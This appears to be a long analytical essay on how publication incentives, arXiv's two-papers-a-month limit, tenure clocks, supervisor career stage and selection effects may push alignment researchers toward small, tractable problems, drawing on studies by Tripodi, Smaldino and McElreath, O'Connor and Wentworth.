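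The reply seems convincing on the narrow point that scientists who use AI post somewhat more papers. But the original study's estimate of 24% to 89% probably overstates the difference, and Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim that AI caused it. Scientists with a lot to write up have more reason to try a writing tool. The original analysis also left out the main AI categories on arXiv, so it is only indirect evidence about alignment researchers. The data end in 2024, before AI agents could carry out most of a study.

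Publishing more papers does not necessarily mean putting less into each one. A researcher who saves a week on writing can spend it on another paper from the same results or on a better experiment.

### A limit of two papers a month

People who run arXiv think many new papers are thin. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) announced a limit of two submissions per person per calendar month, starting October 1. arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September, about twice as many as two years earlier, and these generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Boboris described the limit as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what is reasonable for authors who use AI.

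In its announcement, arXiv complained of "thin papers of narrow scope", and Gault (2026), a reporter at the technology site 404 Media, says it also mentioned salami papers. The complaint comes from people who see the submissions, but arXiv did not estimate how many were salami papers. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, blamed a relatively small proportion of authors for submitting many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate share of the moderators' time.

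Contaldi's data show a different pattern of growth. Since December 2025, soon after companies released AI models that could work on their own for long periods, submissions outside computer science have run 17% above their earlier trend. Mathematics grew most, from 3,945 papers in September 2025 to 8,203 a year later. Contaldi attributes 67% of that growth to more distinct authors, 18% to more papers per author and 15% to smaller teams. The number of people with more than five papers in September rose from 3 to 53, but only to 8 when Contaldi compared samples of equal size.

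These figures are evidence against the idea that a few prolific authors produced most of the increase. They are weaker evidence against slicing, because they count the names that appear within a single month. If the same mathematicians each went from posting 0.2 papers a month to 0.4, at random times, more of them would have a paper in any given September. A breakdown like Contaldi's would then attribute about 86% of the growth to additional authors. A mathematician who posts one slice in September and another in November would also be counted as having a single paper in each month.

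The categories where alignment researchers often post showed no comparable break. The main AI category grew by about 47% a year from 2022 to late 2025 and then stayed slightly below that trend. The category for language research fell well below its own trend. AI agents may have helped to sustain the growth, but there is no sign that they caused a new surge of AI papers in 2026.

arXiv's limit of two papers a month has not reduced total submissions so far. The site received a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The limit allows 24 papers a year, far more than most researchers write even if they split their results into many papers. It also applies to the person who submits a paper, so four coauthors could take turns and post eight a month. It may still spare moderators the worst cases, which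 seems to have been its main purpose, but someone who splits one project into three papers can post two in October and the third in November.

Some of arXiv's other recent rules may have a greater effect on the balance between large and small papers. About a year ago, it began requiring review articles and position papers in computer science to pass peer review before submission. Some of the broadest writing on alignment takes these forms because nobody can yet run the decisive experiment. Researchers can still post a paper on a thin but complete experiment without peer review.

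### Slices and replications in alignment research

Alignment experiments are often easy to split into several papers because researchers build them from interchangeable parts. For example, a group might develop a probe for detecting deception and test it on three language models, with four datasets, against five kinds of attack meant to fool it. The group could publish all the results together, or it could write one paper per model or per attack and reuse most of the code and much of the introduction.

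Splitting results across papers can hide how uneven they are. Turner and colleagues reported all four of their SafeLife tasks in one paper, so readers can see how much the result depends on the task. If each task had been published separately, someone who read only the paper on the easiest one would have thought the method worked much better than it did.

A second paper on the same method is often what the field needs. Methods that work on one model or dataset frequently fail on another, and an overseer needs to know this before relying on them. When Farquhar and colleagues tested the probing method of Burns and colleagues on altered film reviews, they used much of the same set-up and overturned the natural reading of the original result.

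One useful test is whether the second result could have changed what people concluded from the first. A probe that works on one model might well fail on a model that another company trained differently, so a paper that checks this can be a real contribution. Showing that the probe also works on a slightly larger version of the same model is less informative. Timing also helps distinguish slicing from ordinary follow-up work. A group that had all its results when it submitted the first paper, and held some back for a later one, was slicing, but a second paper that took another six months of work to resolve a doubt raised by the first was an ordinary follow-up.

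A replication by an independent team is valuable even if it finds nothing new, because that team may catch a bug or a lucky choice of settings that the original team would repeat. The original team can offer some of the same protection in a follow-up paper by citing the earlier one, listing what the two share and releasing the code. Outsiders usually can't tell when a group obtained its results, but shared code and overlapping test questions are useful clues.

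No one seems to have measured how often alignment researchers slice their work, and the many who work outside universities have less reason to.

Where the incentive applies, it favours projects that are easy to split into several papers. In the invented model, suppose a proof also contains six units of content but makes no sense in pieces, so it can yield only one paper. When each submission subtracts 3 points, the proof earns a net 5 points and a set of experiments that splits cleanly earns 6. When each submission subtracts only 1 point, the proof earns 7 and the experiments earn 10.5, so the advantage of divisible work grows from 1 point to 3.5. A student who notices this has a reason to choose another round of probe experiments over attempting a theorem like that of Friedl and colleagues, even if both would take the same time and teach the field as much.

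Splitting can also make a hard problem a safer choice. In the earlier example of a student with five years to write three papers, choosing the hard problem left a 10% chance of a degree, because two small projects also had to succeed. If a solution to the hard problem naturally divides into three papers, the student only needs to solve it, and the chance rises to 20%. That is still poor, because splitting doesn't help the four students in five who fail to solve the problem. But a department that counts papers and forbids splitting would make ambitious projects even less attractive.

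### The case for small papers

A serious defence of small papers is that other people can use a partial result as soon as it appears. Suppose two teams are working on a problem with two steps. Each step takes a team a year on average, and a breakthrough is equally likely at any time. If neither team publishes until it has finished both steps, the solution takes 1.25 years on average. If the first team to finish step one publishes it at once, both can start on step two, and the average falls to 1 year. With ten teams, publishing the first step cuts the average from 5.6 months to 2.4, because secrecy would leave most of them repeating work that another team had already done.

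A team that has finished the first step must decide whether to publish it now or wait until it has finished the second. Suppose each step brings 10 points of credit and the team has one rival, which publishes everything it finishes. If the team publishes now, it gets 10 points and a 50% chance of winning the second step, for an average total of 15. If it waits, it has a 50% chance of finishing the second step before its rival finishes the first, which would earn 20. Otherwise it loses the credit for the first step but still has a 50% chance of winning the second, worth 5 on average. Waiting is therefore worth 12.5 on average, so the team should publish.

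But if the first step earned only 2 points, publishing would be worth 7 points and waiting would be worth 8.5. A community that gave credit only for complete solutions would encourage researchers to withhold their partial results.

Philosophers and computer scientists have studied more general versions of this choice. Thomas Boyer, in *Is a Bird in the Hand Worth Two in the Bush?* (2014), found that even selfish scientists should publish intermediate results in some simple situations, but that they can do better by withholding them when the steps differ greatly in difficulty or reward. Remco Heesen argued in *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science* (2017) that the wish to get credit first can be enough to make scientists share, without any rule requiring it. Siddhartha Banerjee and colleagues, in *Re-incentivizing Discovery* (2014), proved that researchers on large projects with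 many connected subtasks have good reason to share each solution at once if the rewards are roughly proportional to each subtask's difficulty.

In the splitting model, publishing one paper was best when credit followed content. Rewarding work in proportion to its difficulty is a similar rule, so the two arguments are compatible. A committee that gave small steps small but fair credit would encourage people to publish them early, without encouraging them to split finished work into several papers.

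The defence also depends on when the authors publish. It applies to a group that releases its first result while still working on the second, but not to a group that has finished both and saves one for the next conference deadline, since the delay keeps other people from using a finished result.

Research on latent knowledge gives some support to publishing early. Burns and colleagues published a partial result and described the method clearly enough for others to find its weakness within about a year. If they had waited for a method that worked on questions beyond human knowledge, the field might not have learned of that weakness until much later.

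These models do assume that everyone knows what the steps are and that finishing them solves the problem. Nobody has such a list for alignment, so a published result may turn out not to have been a step. The models also assume that reading takes no time. Avasthi (2026) objects to arXiv's limit partly because people who work with AI tools can now go from one question to a result and on to the next question in days, and the limit ties the amount of science on the site to the time of volunteer moderators. She has a point that moderators' time is a strange measure of how much science there should be. But a partial result speeds up discovery only if the people who need it find it among some 40,000 other papers that month. Posting a thin paper saves its writers time but leaves readers and reviewers with most of the work of finding out whether it matters.

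## How the tenure clock changes research

A graduate who wins a professorship in the United States starts another fixed term, with a tenure review in about the sixth year. Passing it removes the deadline for good. If deadlines push people toward safe problems, professors should take on riskier ones after tenure. The best evidence partly fits this, but the rise in novelty after tenure is small and may have causes other than the deadline.

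### Selection, pressure and freedom

*Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes three possible effects of tenure. The hard six-year test may select people who would work hard under any rules. Junior professors may publish as much as they can before the decision in order to get tenure, in which case their output should fall afterwards. And tenure may free professors to take risks, because they can then spend years on an idea that fails and still have a job.

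All three could be true at once. In Gross and Bergstrom's hidden-action model, guaranteed pay fails because people can do nothing and still be paid. Tenure could avoid this if the test before it screened out people inclined to idle.

### Publication rates

Tripodi and colleagues used a near-complete list of professors at American universities that grant PhDs to find people whose title changed from assistant to associate professor between 2012 and 2015. They tracked the publications of 12,611 of them, in 15 disciplines, for five years before and five years after the change. The new title is a stand-in for tenure, though Kellogg Insight's *Is Tenure a Golden Age for Research?* (2025) points out that the two don't coincide at every university.

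Publication rates rose steeply before tenure, typically peaked the year before it, and on average stayed close to the peak afterwards. Age alone would explain this poorly, because most of these professors got tenure between 6 and 14 years after their PhD, and the rise levelled off around tenure whether it came early or late in that range.

After tenure, output fell in business, economics, mathematics, sociology and political science. It held up in the other ten disciplines, including computer science, where professors tend to run laboratories or large groups with grants, students and postdocs. Hardly anyone in any field stopped publishing altogether. *Do Economists Swing for the Fences after Tenure?* (Brogaard, Engelberg and Van Wesep, 2018), an earlier study of top economics and finance departments, also found that output peaked at tenure and then fell for a decade.

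Output in computer science may be steady because tenure committees there select people who keep working. Professors with students also can't easily slow down, because the students still need papers. The deadline may keep affecting a tenured professor's choice of projects through those students, though Tripodi and colleagues did not test this.

### New topics and unusual combinations

To see whether professors changed direction, Tripodi and colleagues linked any two of a professor's papers that cited some of the same work, then used an algorithm to sort the linked papers into topics. They did this for the 8,963 professors with at least five papers before tenure and five after. About two thirds took up a new topic after tenure, and about a third dropped an old one. Nearly everyone kept working on at least one earlier topic.

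The two-thirds figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, since many researchers would start something new in any five years. The number of papers on pre-tenure topics rose and then fell in every discipline, which is more informative. In fields where total output did not fall, papers on new topics offset the decline.

A topic that is new to a professor may not be new to science. To measure novelty to science, the researchers took each pair of journals in a paper's reference list and compared how often papers cite the two together with how often they would if citations were shuffled at random. They called a paper novel if its more unusual pairs (those at the 10th percentile) occurred less often than chance would predict.

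They also used a second measure, which adjusts for year and subfield:

Commonness(i, j) = (Nᵢⱼ × N) / (Nᵢ × Nⱼ)

N is the number of journal pairs in all the reference lists from that subfield and year, Nᵢ and Nⱼ are the numbers of pairs that include journal i and journal j, and Nᵢⱼ is the number that include both. Suppose there are a million pairs, of which 10,000 include journal i and 2,000 include journal j. By chance, about 20 pairs would include both. If only 5 do, the commonness of that pair is 5/20, or 0.25. A paper counts as novel if it is in the tenth of its subfield's papers with the least common pairs.

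Novelty rose after tenure on both measures. Tripodi and colleagues compared each professor's papers with the same professor's earlier ones, adjusting for subfield, and found that a paper written after tenure was 1.6 percentage points more likely to be novel on the first measure. The difference was 0.7 points when they compared papers in the same journal, so more than half of the increase was associated with publishing in different journals.

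These effects are small. The sample averaged about 32 papers per person over the eleven years. If half of those came after tenure, a 1.6-point increase means one additional novel paper for every four professors in five years. Kellogg Insight describes professors as "much more likely" to do research that is new to science after tenure, which seems overstated.

Neither measure captures how large a problem is. A modest probing experiment that cites neuroscience alongside machine learning might count as novel when an ambitious theorem that cites the usual theory journals does not. The study is therefore better evidence about how conventional the work of junior professors is than about whether they choose paper-sized problems.

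### Fewer highly cited papers

Tripodi and colleagues defined a hit as a paper among the 5% most cited in its subfield and year. Across the disciplines, hits made up a larger share of professors' papers before tenure than after it, and the number of hits per year generally fell after tenure too. Professors also tended to publish their most cited paper before tenure.

New topics don't seem to explain the drop in hit papers after tenure. Among the roughly 5,000 professors who started one, papers on the new topic were hits more often than papers that continued an old topic after tenure. Papers on the old topics had been hits most often before tenure, so these professors may have switched because they were running out of good ideas on those topics.

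Brogaard and colleagues found that after economists got tenure, the share of their papers that were "home runs" fell and the share that were poorly cited rose. This looks more like a drop in quality than greater risk-taking, because bigger gambles of the same average quality should produce more great successes as well as more failures.

However, a count of hits doesn't measure their value. A project with a 10% chance of a hit worth 1 unit is worth 0.1 on average. One with a 5% chance of a hit worth 3 units is worth 0.15, but a professor who switches to the second kind will have half as many hits. Unusual work may also take longer to attract citations, and the newest papers in the sample had only a few years to do so.

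The years under the tenure clock produced slightly less novel work, but also the work that other scientists used most. The clock could seem helpful to someone who thinks alignment mainly needs dependable methods for others to build on, but a person who thinks the field is working on the wrong questions would probably accept fewer highly cited papers in return for more unusual attempts. Citations can't show which of them is right, because a paper can be useful to many researchers and still do little to answer the question it was meant to address, as Turner came to believe about the power-seeking theorems.

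### What the comparison groups rule out

Tripodi and colleagues compared the tenured professors with people who had earned PhDs in the same year and subfield but had not received tenure by the end of the study. They also compared them with people who had moved to Britain, Germany or France after similar American doctorates, and with people who had joined US government organisations such as national laboratories. They also used personnel records from two large universities to compare tenure-track staff with colleagues who weren't eligible for tenure.

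None of these groups had the sudden change in publication rate, so the change is unlikely to come from ageing, the year people trained, or something that happened to all scientists at the time. It appears to be connected with tenure.

Cause and effect are harder to establish, because universities don't grant tenure at random and may promote people when their records are at their best. Suppose every junior professor has an even chance of writing a hit in the five years before the tenure decision and the same chance in the five years after, and universities promote only those who wrote one before the decision. Every tenured professor would then have a hit before tenure, but only about half would have one afterwards, even though nobody had changed how they worked.

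This could well explain some of the fall in hits. It explains the publication rates less convincingly, because output that was high by luck should drop after the tenure decision, and in most fields it didn't.

Everyone in the main sample won tenure, so it would not include a professor who spent six years on the diamond problem, published almost nothing and had to leave. Those who won tenure may have taken fewer risks than those who didn't, or may have taken the same risks and been lucky. The sample could therefore make junior professors look more cautious than they are, and exaggerate the change in novelty at tenure.

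The comparisons also mostly measure how much people published. Novelty rose gradually, and Tripodi and colleagues saw no obvious sharp break at tenure, so their case for linking novelty to the tenure clock is weaker, and they describe the association as correlational. In Physics World's *Tenured scientists in the US slow down and produce less impactful work*, Tripodi calls the tenure contract "a strong incentive" to publish as much as possible and avoid projects likely to fail. That interpretation is reasonable, but publication records don't include the projects people avoided.

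Research grants also provide evidence on the effects of security. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) summarises a 2022 study of the European Research Council by Veugelers and colleagues. Early-career scientists who won a grant were more likely to do risky research than unsuccessful applicants, but there was no such effect for advanced researchers. This is consistent with security mattering most to people who lack it. The study also found that the selection process penalised high-risk work, so scientists may have had to appear cautious to get the funding that let them take risks.

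### The cost of changing field

Alignment is a young field, and many people who might contribute have built their records in other fields. Moving puts them at a disadvantage. In a 2025 study of millions of papers in *Nature*, Ryan Hill and colleagues found that the further scientists moved from their recent work, the less impact their new work had. They called this the *pivot penalty*, and measured how far an author had moved by comparing the journals cited in a new paper with those cited in the author's recent work. Patents followed the same pattern. The penalty also applied to scientists who turned to COVID-19, so the urgency of a new subject doesn't remove it.

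The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025) says an earlier version of the study explored the benefits of pivoting too little, and questions its use of journals instead of fields. Timing might also explain some of the pivot penalty, because early citations will understate the value of moving to a new area if the benefits come later.

An assistant professor's tenure reviewers have only the early citations to go on. A cryptographer in the second year of a tenure-track post who wants to work on eliciting latent knowledge would use up a sixth of the tenure clock by spending a year learning the field. The resulting papers would probably have less impact than more cryptography papers would have had, and the outside professors who write tenure letters may not know the new field well. It would take less time to find an alignment question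 that existing cryptographic methods already fit. This may bring useful tools into the field, but it means the researcher chooses the question to suit the tools.

Records of topic changes fit this account loosely. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* (Zeng et al., 2019) found that the most productive scientists switched topics less than average during the first twelve years of their careers and more than average later. One possible reason, unrelated to tenure, is that young scientists switch when their first topic is going badly.

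The penalty also begins before the tenure clock starts. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that applicants who were changing discipline were at a disadvantage in doctoral admissions. Those who enrolled were less likely to graduate, and no more likely to have exceptional publications or citations. A recommendation from someone who published in the new discipline appeared to remove about three quarters of the disadvantage at admission, though the evidence is only suggestive. If the same holds for alignment, each established professor who moves into the field makes it easier for students to enter it too.

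### From the professor's clock to the student's project

An adviser's tenure deadline may affect a student's thesis, just as the student's own deadline does. Junior professors usually publish with their students, and they need those papers before their tenure review.

A professor who starts in September 2027 will begin the sixth year, and the tenure review, in September 2032. A first student who joins in September 2028 and takes the median 5.7 years will finish in the spring of 2034. If the student begins a three-year problem in September 2029, after a year of courses, the work will end just as the review begins. If it fails, the student still has more than a year and a half to do something else, but the professor has nothing from three years of the student's work. The professor therefore has reason to suggest three one-year problems, even though the student could take the risk of a longer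 one. The student may agree, since a professor who is denied tenure will have to leave.

This is an inference about motives, and no study seems to have tested it directly. The nearest evidence is *Advisor career stage and PhD advisee outcomes* (Hong, Liu and Ni, 2026), which matched 250,838 American doctoral graduates with their supervisors and compared similar students of early-career and late-career supervisors. For most of the student's training, early-career supervisors were within ten years of their own PhD, and late-career supervisors were more than twenty years past theirs.

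Students of early-career supervisors published more during the doctorate than students of late-career supervisors, by about 6% of their field's average, and their papers received more citations. Students of late-career supervisors scored slightly higher on disruption, a measure of whether later papers cite a work without also citing what it built on. The difference was 0.006, on a scale where supervisors averaged about 0.45, and it was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for how disruptive the supervisors' own papers were.

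The extra papers are consistent with tenure pressure passing from supervisors to students. But junior supervisors also tend to spend more time with each student and work more directly on their projects, which would raise output even if the choice of problem stayed the same. Supervisors and students also choose each other, and ambitious students who want an academic career may prefer a younger supervisor.

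The study treats mathematics and computing as one field, in which students of early-career supervisors again published more. Late-career supervisors' students had higher disruption scores in engineering, the natural sciences and the social sciences, but not in this field. This is some evidence that students of junior professors in computing write more papers, but little evidence that their work is less original.

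Those papers seem to help the students. In mathematics and computing, students of early-career supervisors had about 16% better odds of getting a faculty post in the United States than students of late-career supervisors. That gap was no longer significant after Hong and colleagues adjusted for the students' own publications and citations. A student who works to a junior professor's deadline may be making a sensible career decision.

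Hong and colleagues suggest that universities pair junior and senior supervisors. A tenured co-supervisor could take responsibility for a hard problem that needs three years, while the junior professor and the student worked on something shorter. The student would still need enough papers to graduate, but at least one supervisor's job would not depend on solving the hard problem.

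## How selection can favour easy problems without anyone intending it

A field can drift toward easier problems even if none of its researchers picks a problem to please a committee. Professors who publish a lot tend to train more of the next generation of professors, and students often work the way their supervisors do. If people who work on easy problems are more likely to keep their jobs and train others, work on easy problems will spread. This is a *selection effect*, a change in a field caused by who stays in it and trains others, without anyone changing their behaviour on purpose.

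### Honest but careless laboratories

A well-known model of selection in science concerns careless methods. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, simulated 100 laboratories that test hypotheses and try to publish the results. One new hypothesis in ten is true. No lab ever cheats, but labs differ in effort, e, which runs from 1 to 100 and stands for the rigour of their experiments and statistics. Rigour takes time, so at each step a lab starts a study with probability

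Chance of a new study = 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀ e

Each lab also has a power, W, which is its chance of getting a positive result when the hypothesis is true. Its false-positive rate, α, is its chance of getting a positive result when the hypothesis is false:

α = W / [1 + (1 − W) × e]

At any power below 1, more effort lowers the false-positive rate. At a power of 1, the false-positive rate is also 1, because a lab can be sure of never missing a true hypothesis only by declaring every hypothesis true. The labs start with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75, which gives a false-positive rate of 5%.

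Journals in the model publish every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones, and each publication earns the lab one point. After each step, the oldest of ten randomly chosen labs closes. The lab with the most points in another randomly chosen ten then founds a new lab, which inherits the founding lab's methods with occasional small random changes.

With power fixed at 0.8, the formulas give these results:

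| Effort | New studies per step | False-positive rate | Publications per step | Share of publications that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.625 | 5% | 0.08 | 36% |
| 15 | 0.765 | 20% | 0.20 | 69% |
| 1 | 1 | 67% | 0.68 | 88% |

In Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, careless labs publish more, so they start more new labs. When they held statistical power constant and let effort change over a million steps, effort fell and false discoveries rose. When they instead held effort constant and let power change, labs ended up declaring every hypothesis true.

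A lab that cuts its effort from 75 to 15 publishes about two and a half times as much but starts only 22% more studies. Most of the gain comes from extra false positives, which journals in the model can't tell from real discoveries. A researcher who chooses a small problem and solves it honestly gets the extra speed but not the extra false positives, so the model's dramatic decline doesn't carry over directly to problem choice. The hypotheses in the model also don't differ in size or importance. Smaldino and McElreath mention hard problems only in passing, warning that people who pursue complex questions may end up without jobs if shallower work produces more papers.

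### Why replication didn't stop the decline

In Smaldino and McElreath's model, effort collapsed even when the model rewarded labs for checking one another's results. Journals accepted every replication, each was worth half a point, and a lab whose result failed to replicate lost 100 points. Under these incentives, the share of studies that labs spent on replication rose only from 1% to about 8%. When the modellers forced labs to spend a quarter or even half of their studies on replication, effort fell more slowly but still reached its minimum.

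To find out why, they ran a simpler version without evolution, in which half the labs had an effort of 75 and half had 15. With enough replication, the careful labs could score higher on average. But some careless labs were lucky and never got caught, and these had the highest scores. Since the top lab in each group of ten founds the next lab, the average score has little effect on which labs spread.

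This conclusion depends on how strongly a field favours its top performers. Smaldino and McElreath point out that a few elite universities produce most new tenure-track professors in the United States, which gives some support to their assumption. They also accept that many hiring committees try to judge quality, which may be enough to keep standards high in some fields.

### Fifty years of statistical power

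For evidence from real science, Smaldino and McElreath looked at statistical power, the chance that a study's test detects an effect that exists. They combined 44 reviews of papers published in the social and behavioural sciences between 1960 and 2011. Average power to detect a small effect was 0.24, so a typical study would miss such an effect about three times in four. Psychologists have known since at least 1962 that many studies have too few participants to detect small effects, but power showed no sign of improving. The year explained only about 0.1% of the variation between reviews.

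This is good evidence that decades of advice did little, but weaker evidence of selection, because rigour falls in the simulations, whereas power in the reviews was low throughout the period. Selection might have lowered power before 1960, or researchers might have preferred small studies because they cost less. Smaldino and McElreath concede that they can't tell which from the data, which is partly why they built a model.

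Leibel found that early-career researchers' fractional output has barely changed since the late 1990s. This is also slight evidence against the idea that selection keeps favouring faster producers, at least outside computer science.

### When effort helps a laboratory publish

Careless labs don't always win. Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, changed one assumption, that every lab draws its hypotheses from the same bag. In their version, a lab can use theory and earlier research to pick hypotheses that are more likely to be true:

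Chance that a hypothesis is true = [b₀ + b₁ × (e − 1)] / e

Here b₀ (1% in their main simulations) is the chance for a lab that makes the minimum effort, and b₁ (25%) is the most that effort can achieve. They also changed the false-positive formula so that even the most careful lab has a minimum false-positive rate, which depends on how good the field's methods are.

The next table applies their formulas to labs with the most sensitive methods, which always spread in this model. It assumes that the minimum false-positive rate is 4% and that careful labs don't miss any true results.

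| Effort | Chance that the hypothesis is true | False-positive rate | Publications per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 13% | 8% | 0.19 |
| 7 | 22% | 5% | 0.21 |
| 100 | 25% | 4% | 0.17 |

A lab with an effort of 7 publishes slightly less if it cuts that to 2, because it tests weaker hypotheses and still rejects most of the false ones. Small changes in method therefore don't increase publications, and careful work can persist. But a lab that abandoned all effort would publish almost five times as much. The field has two stable states, and which one it reaches depends largely on where it starts.

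Stewart and Plotkin found that the good state requires better hypotheses to take effort. When every lab was given hypotheses with a 25% chance of being true, effort collapsed just as it did with poor hypotheses. Careful methods must also be accurate enough. With b₁ at 25% and no replication, the minimum false-positive rate could be no higher than about 8%, although stronger theory allowed somewhat worse methods. Replication could rescue a field that narrowly missed these conditions, but only if labs also used theory. The bad state stayed stable in every case where a new result was rewarded at least as much as a replication.

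These conditions probably hold for some narrow alignment questions. A student who understands how a language model stores information may make better guesses about where to train a probe, and can check the results against known answers. The conditions look much less plausible for finding out what information a model stores when no person can check the answer, because researchers lack both an accepted theory and an accurate test. Even in the good state, labs gain by publishing true results, whether or not those results matter. The counter-model gives a reason to hope for careful small papers, but doesn't show that selection will favour large questions.

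### Risky laboratories and their students

*The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*, a 2017 draft by the philosopher Cailin O'Connor, models problem choice more directly. O'Connor kept the cycle of closing and founding labs but replaced careful and careless methods with safe and risky projects. A safe project succeeds 80% of the time and earns one point, while a risky project succeeds less often but earns between 2 and 20 points. Some risky labs have better ideas than others, so each has its own success rate, and low rates are more common than high ones.

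In one set of simulations, a risky success earned 7 points and no risky lab could succeed more than 18% of the time. At these settings, O'Connor's formula for success rates implies that about a third of new risky labs never succeed. The average new risky lab earns 0.36 points a round, less than half of a safe lab's 0.8. But the best earn up to 1.26 points a round, and about 18% of risky labs can expect to earn more than a safe lab.

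That minority can be enough for risk-taking to spread, because only the top lab in each sample founds a new one, and the top lab is often risky. O'Connor found that risky science could take over even when its average score was much lower, and that the expected score of the best risky lab predicted the outcome better than the average did.

Stronger competition helped the risky labs in O'Connor's model, although the philosopher Kyle Stanford had suggested that competition for jobs makes scientists more cautious. Competition in the model is stronger when each new lab comes from the best of a larger sample. If half the labs are risky and the other settings are as above, a sample of two has about a 17% chance of containing a risky lab that can expect to outscore the safe ones, and a sample of ten has about a 61% chance.

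All this assumes that students inherit their supervisor's success rate along with the taste for risk. O'Connor doubts that they do. A student of an economist who models household bargaining can build another such model, but Einstein's students couldn't repeat his successes. So O'Connor let some students of risky labs draw a new success rate at random. The more often this happened, the more often safe science took over. This is because a student who leaves the best risky lab and draws a new rate can expect 0.36 points a round, while a student from any safe lab can expect 0.8.

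The alignment student in the earlier example, who gives three years to a hard problem, faces less favourable rules than O'Connor's risk-takers. If a committee counts papers, a major result earns one point, the same as any other paper. The best risky lab would then average 0.18 points a round and have almost no chance against labs that earn 0.8. O'Connor also acknowledges leaving out young scientists' need to publish quickly to get a job, which might favour dependable projects. A lab in the model lasts about 100 rounds on average, so one with an 18% success rate can expect about 18 successes, whereas a doctoral student has time for perhaps one or two attempts at something hard.

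Some kinds of success in alignment are easier to pass from supervisor to student than others. A student has no reason to repeat a proof like that of Friedl and colleagues, although it may suggest related theorems. A new experimental method is easier to hand on, but a student who inherits a working method will probably use it on fairly safe problems, as students did with gene sequencing in cancer research. In that case, the successful risk-taker would have more and more academic descendants, but they would stop taking risks. O'Connor's main simulations don't include this switch from risky to safe work, because in them the students of risky labs always take risks.

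O'Connor presents the model as showing how selection could make science more conservative, not that it has done so.

### Alice and Bob

The best-known argument that something similar has happened in alignment is *The Field of AI Alignment*, a LessWrong post from December 2024 by the alignment researcher John Wentworth. He imagines two recent computer science graduates who are new to the field. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the question about the diamond in the vault. She learns why it is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical work on AI governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. He has modest results to show, so he keeps going and funders keep paying him.

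Nobody in this story behaves badly. Funders can easily see that Bob has produced something, and can hardly measure whether it makes human survival more likely. Wentworth concludes that most of the field ends up on easy problems, whether or not they are the right ones. (A separate part of the post claims that researchers flinch from hard problems.)

The argument resembles the formal models but leaves out inheritance, one of their main ingredients. Natural selection requires that individuals differ, that the differences affect who survives, and that offspring inherit them. Alice and Bob differ, and the difference decides who stays, but neither passes on their approach to students or imitators. The example therefore shows only filtering, which has a limited effect on its own.

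Suppose 100 people enter a field every year and half of them start on hard problems. Each year, half of the people on hard problems leave, but only a tenth of those on easy problems do. The field settles at about 600 people, of whom 100, or 17%, work on hard problems. That is much lower than the 50% among newcomers, but the share stops falling because new people keep starting on hard problems.

Suppose newcomers begin to copy the people already in the field, so that 17% of the next group start on hard problems, and each later group matches the share it finds. After five years, less than 2% of the field works on hard problems, and the share keeps shrinking. Selection is therefore a much greater danger if newcomers learn what to work on from the researchers who stayed.

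New researchers probably learn which problems to work on from established ones, at least to some extent. Many enter through programmes such as MATS, which pairs them with experienced mentors, and students generally choose from problems that their supervisors know. The lack of published failures adds to this. Several commenters on *The Field of AI Alignment* pointed out that people seldom write up an approach that went nowhere, so newcomers see the results of projects that worked and hear nothing about those that failed. Publishing failures would at least save others from repeating months of work, though it might also put people off trying.

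Speed is another difference. Smaldino and McElreath ran their simulations for a million steps, or about 10,000 average lab lifetimes, and O'Connor's lasted about ten. Alignment research has hardly had time for two academic generations, so selection through professors and their students can't have done much yet, unless labs also copy successful peers, which Smaldino and McElreath expect would speed it up. A filter that acts within months, like the one Alice faces, could have changed the field already.

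Alice also gets much less time than O'Connor's risky labs. If she had a single attempt at average odds in that model, she would succeed about 5% of the time, while Bob would succeed 80% of the time. A funder who renewed only people with a result would keep about sixteen Bobs for every Alice. Rare large successes help risk-takers in O'Connor's model, but they can't help people who leave before they have one.

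### What records would test the argument

Wentworth assumes that most of the field works on easy problems, and offers no data on who left. In the comments, one reader who had met between 100 and 200 people in AI safety over about two years thought the vast majority were doing tractable, comfortable work. This describes the field's current make-up but doesn't explain how it came about. Another reader said they had repeatedly spent months on the hard version of the problem, alone and without funding, and burned out each time. That is much closer to Alice's story, but it is one case.

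A proper test would start with a list of newcomers and their first projects, drawn from a source such as grant applications or the intake of a training programme. People who didn't know what later happened to the newcomers would rate how hard and how important each project was. Several years later, researchers could find out who had left the field, who had switched problems, and who was training others.

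Suppose 40 of 100 newcomers start on hard problems, and five years later only 10 of those 40 still work on them. If the other 30 left the field, that would be evidence of selection. If they stayed and moved to easier problems, that would be evidence that they changed their behaviour, perhaps because of incentives or because they learned something. Researchers would also need to compare people of similar ability and prospects, since those who choose hard problems may have better job offers elsewhere.

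Such records seem to exist. Wentworth believed that student clubs in the effective altruism movement had been the main route into the field. A commenter with figures from MATS replied that only about 20% of participants in roughly its last four programmes had been undergraduates, and that about half of those it accepted were working professionals. An organisation that tracks its entrants can therefore correct a confident impression about them, though these figures don't test the selection argument.

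Some of the testimony fits incentives better than selection. One junior researcher wrote in the comments that nearly everyone at that stage chases papers for longer than they should, and that short grants, which require visible progress, had delayed their own decision to stop. This person knew about the pressure and chose to stop. Both processes may be at work, and longer grants would weaken both.

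As another commenter noted, funders can't easily tell whom to support if good work can show nothing for years. A funder who renewed everyone with as little to show as Alice would also renew people who had done nothing. The same problem leads the scientists in Gross and Bergstrom's model to reward results, even though doing so discourages risk.

### Is an easy problem a bad choice?

Several readers objected that easy problems are often the right ones. One, reviewing the post a year later, argued that much of what Wentworth criticises is "correct prioritization by tractability". Working on an important problem is a poor use of a researcher's time if nobody can make progress on it, and Alice seems right to leave. Wentworth accepts that easy problems might be the right ones. The selection argument only implies that their popularity is poor evidence of their value, because they would be popular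 whether or not they were valuable.

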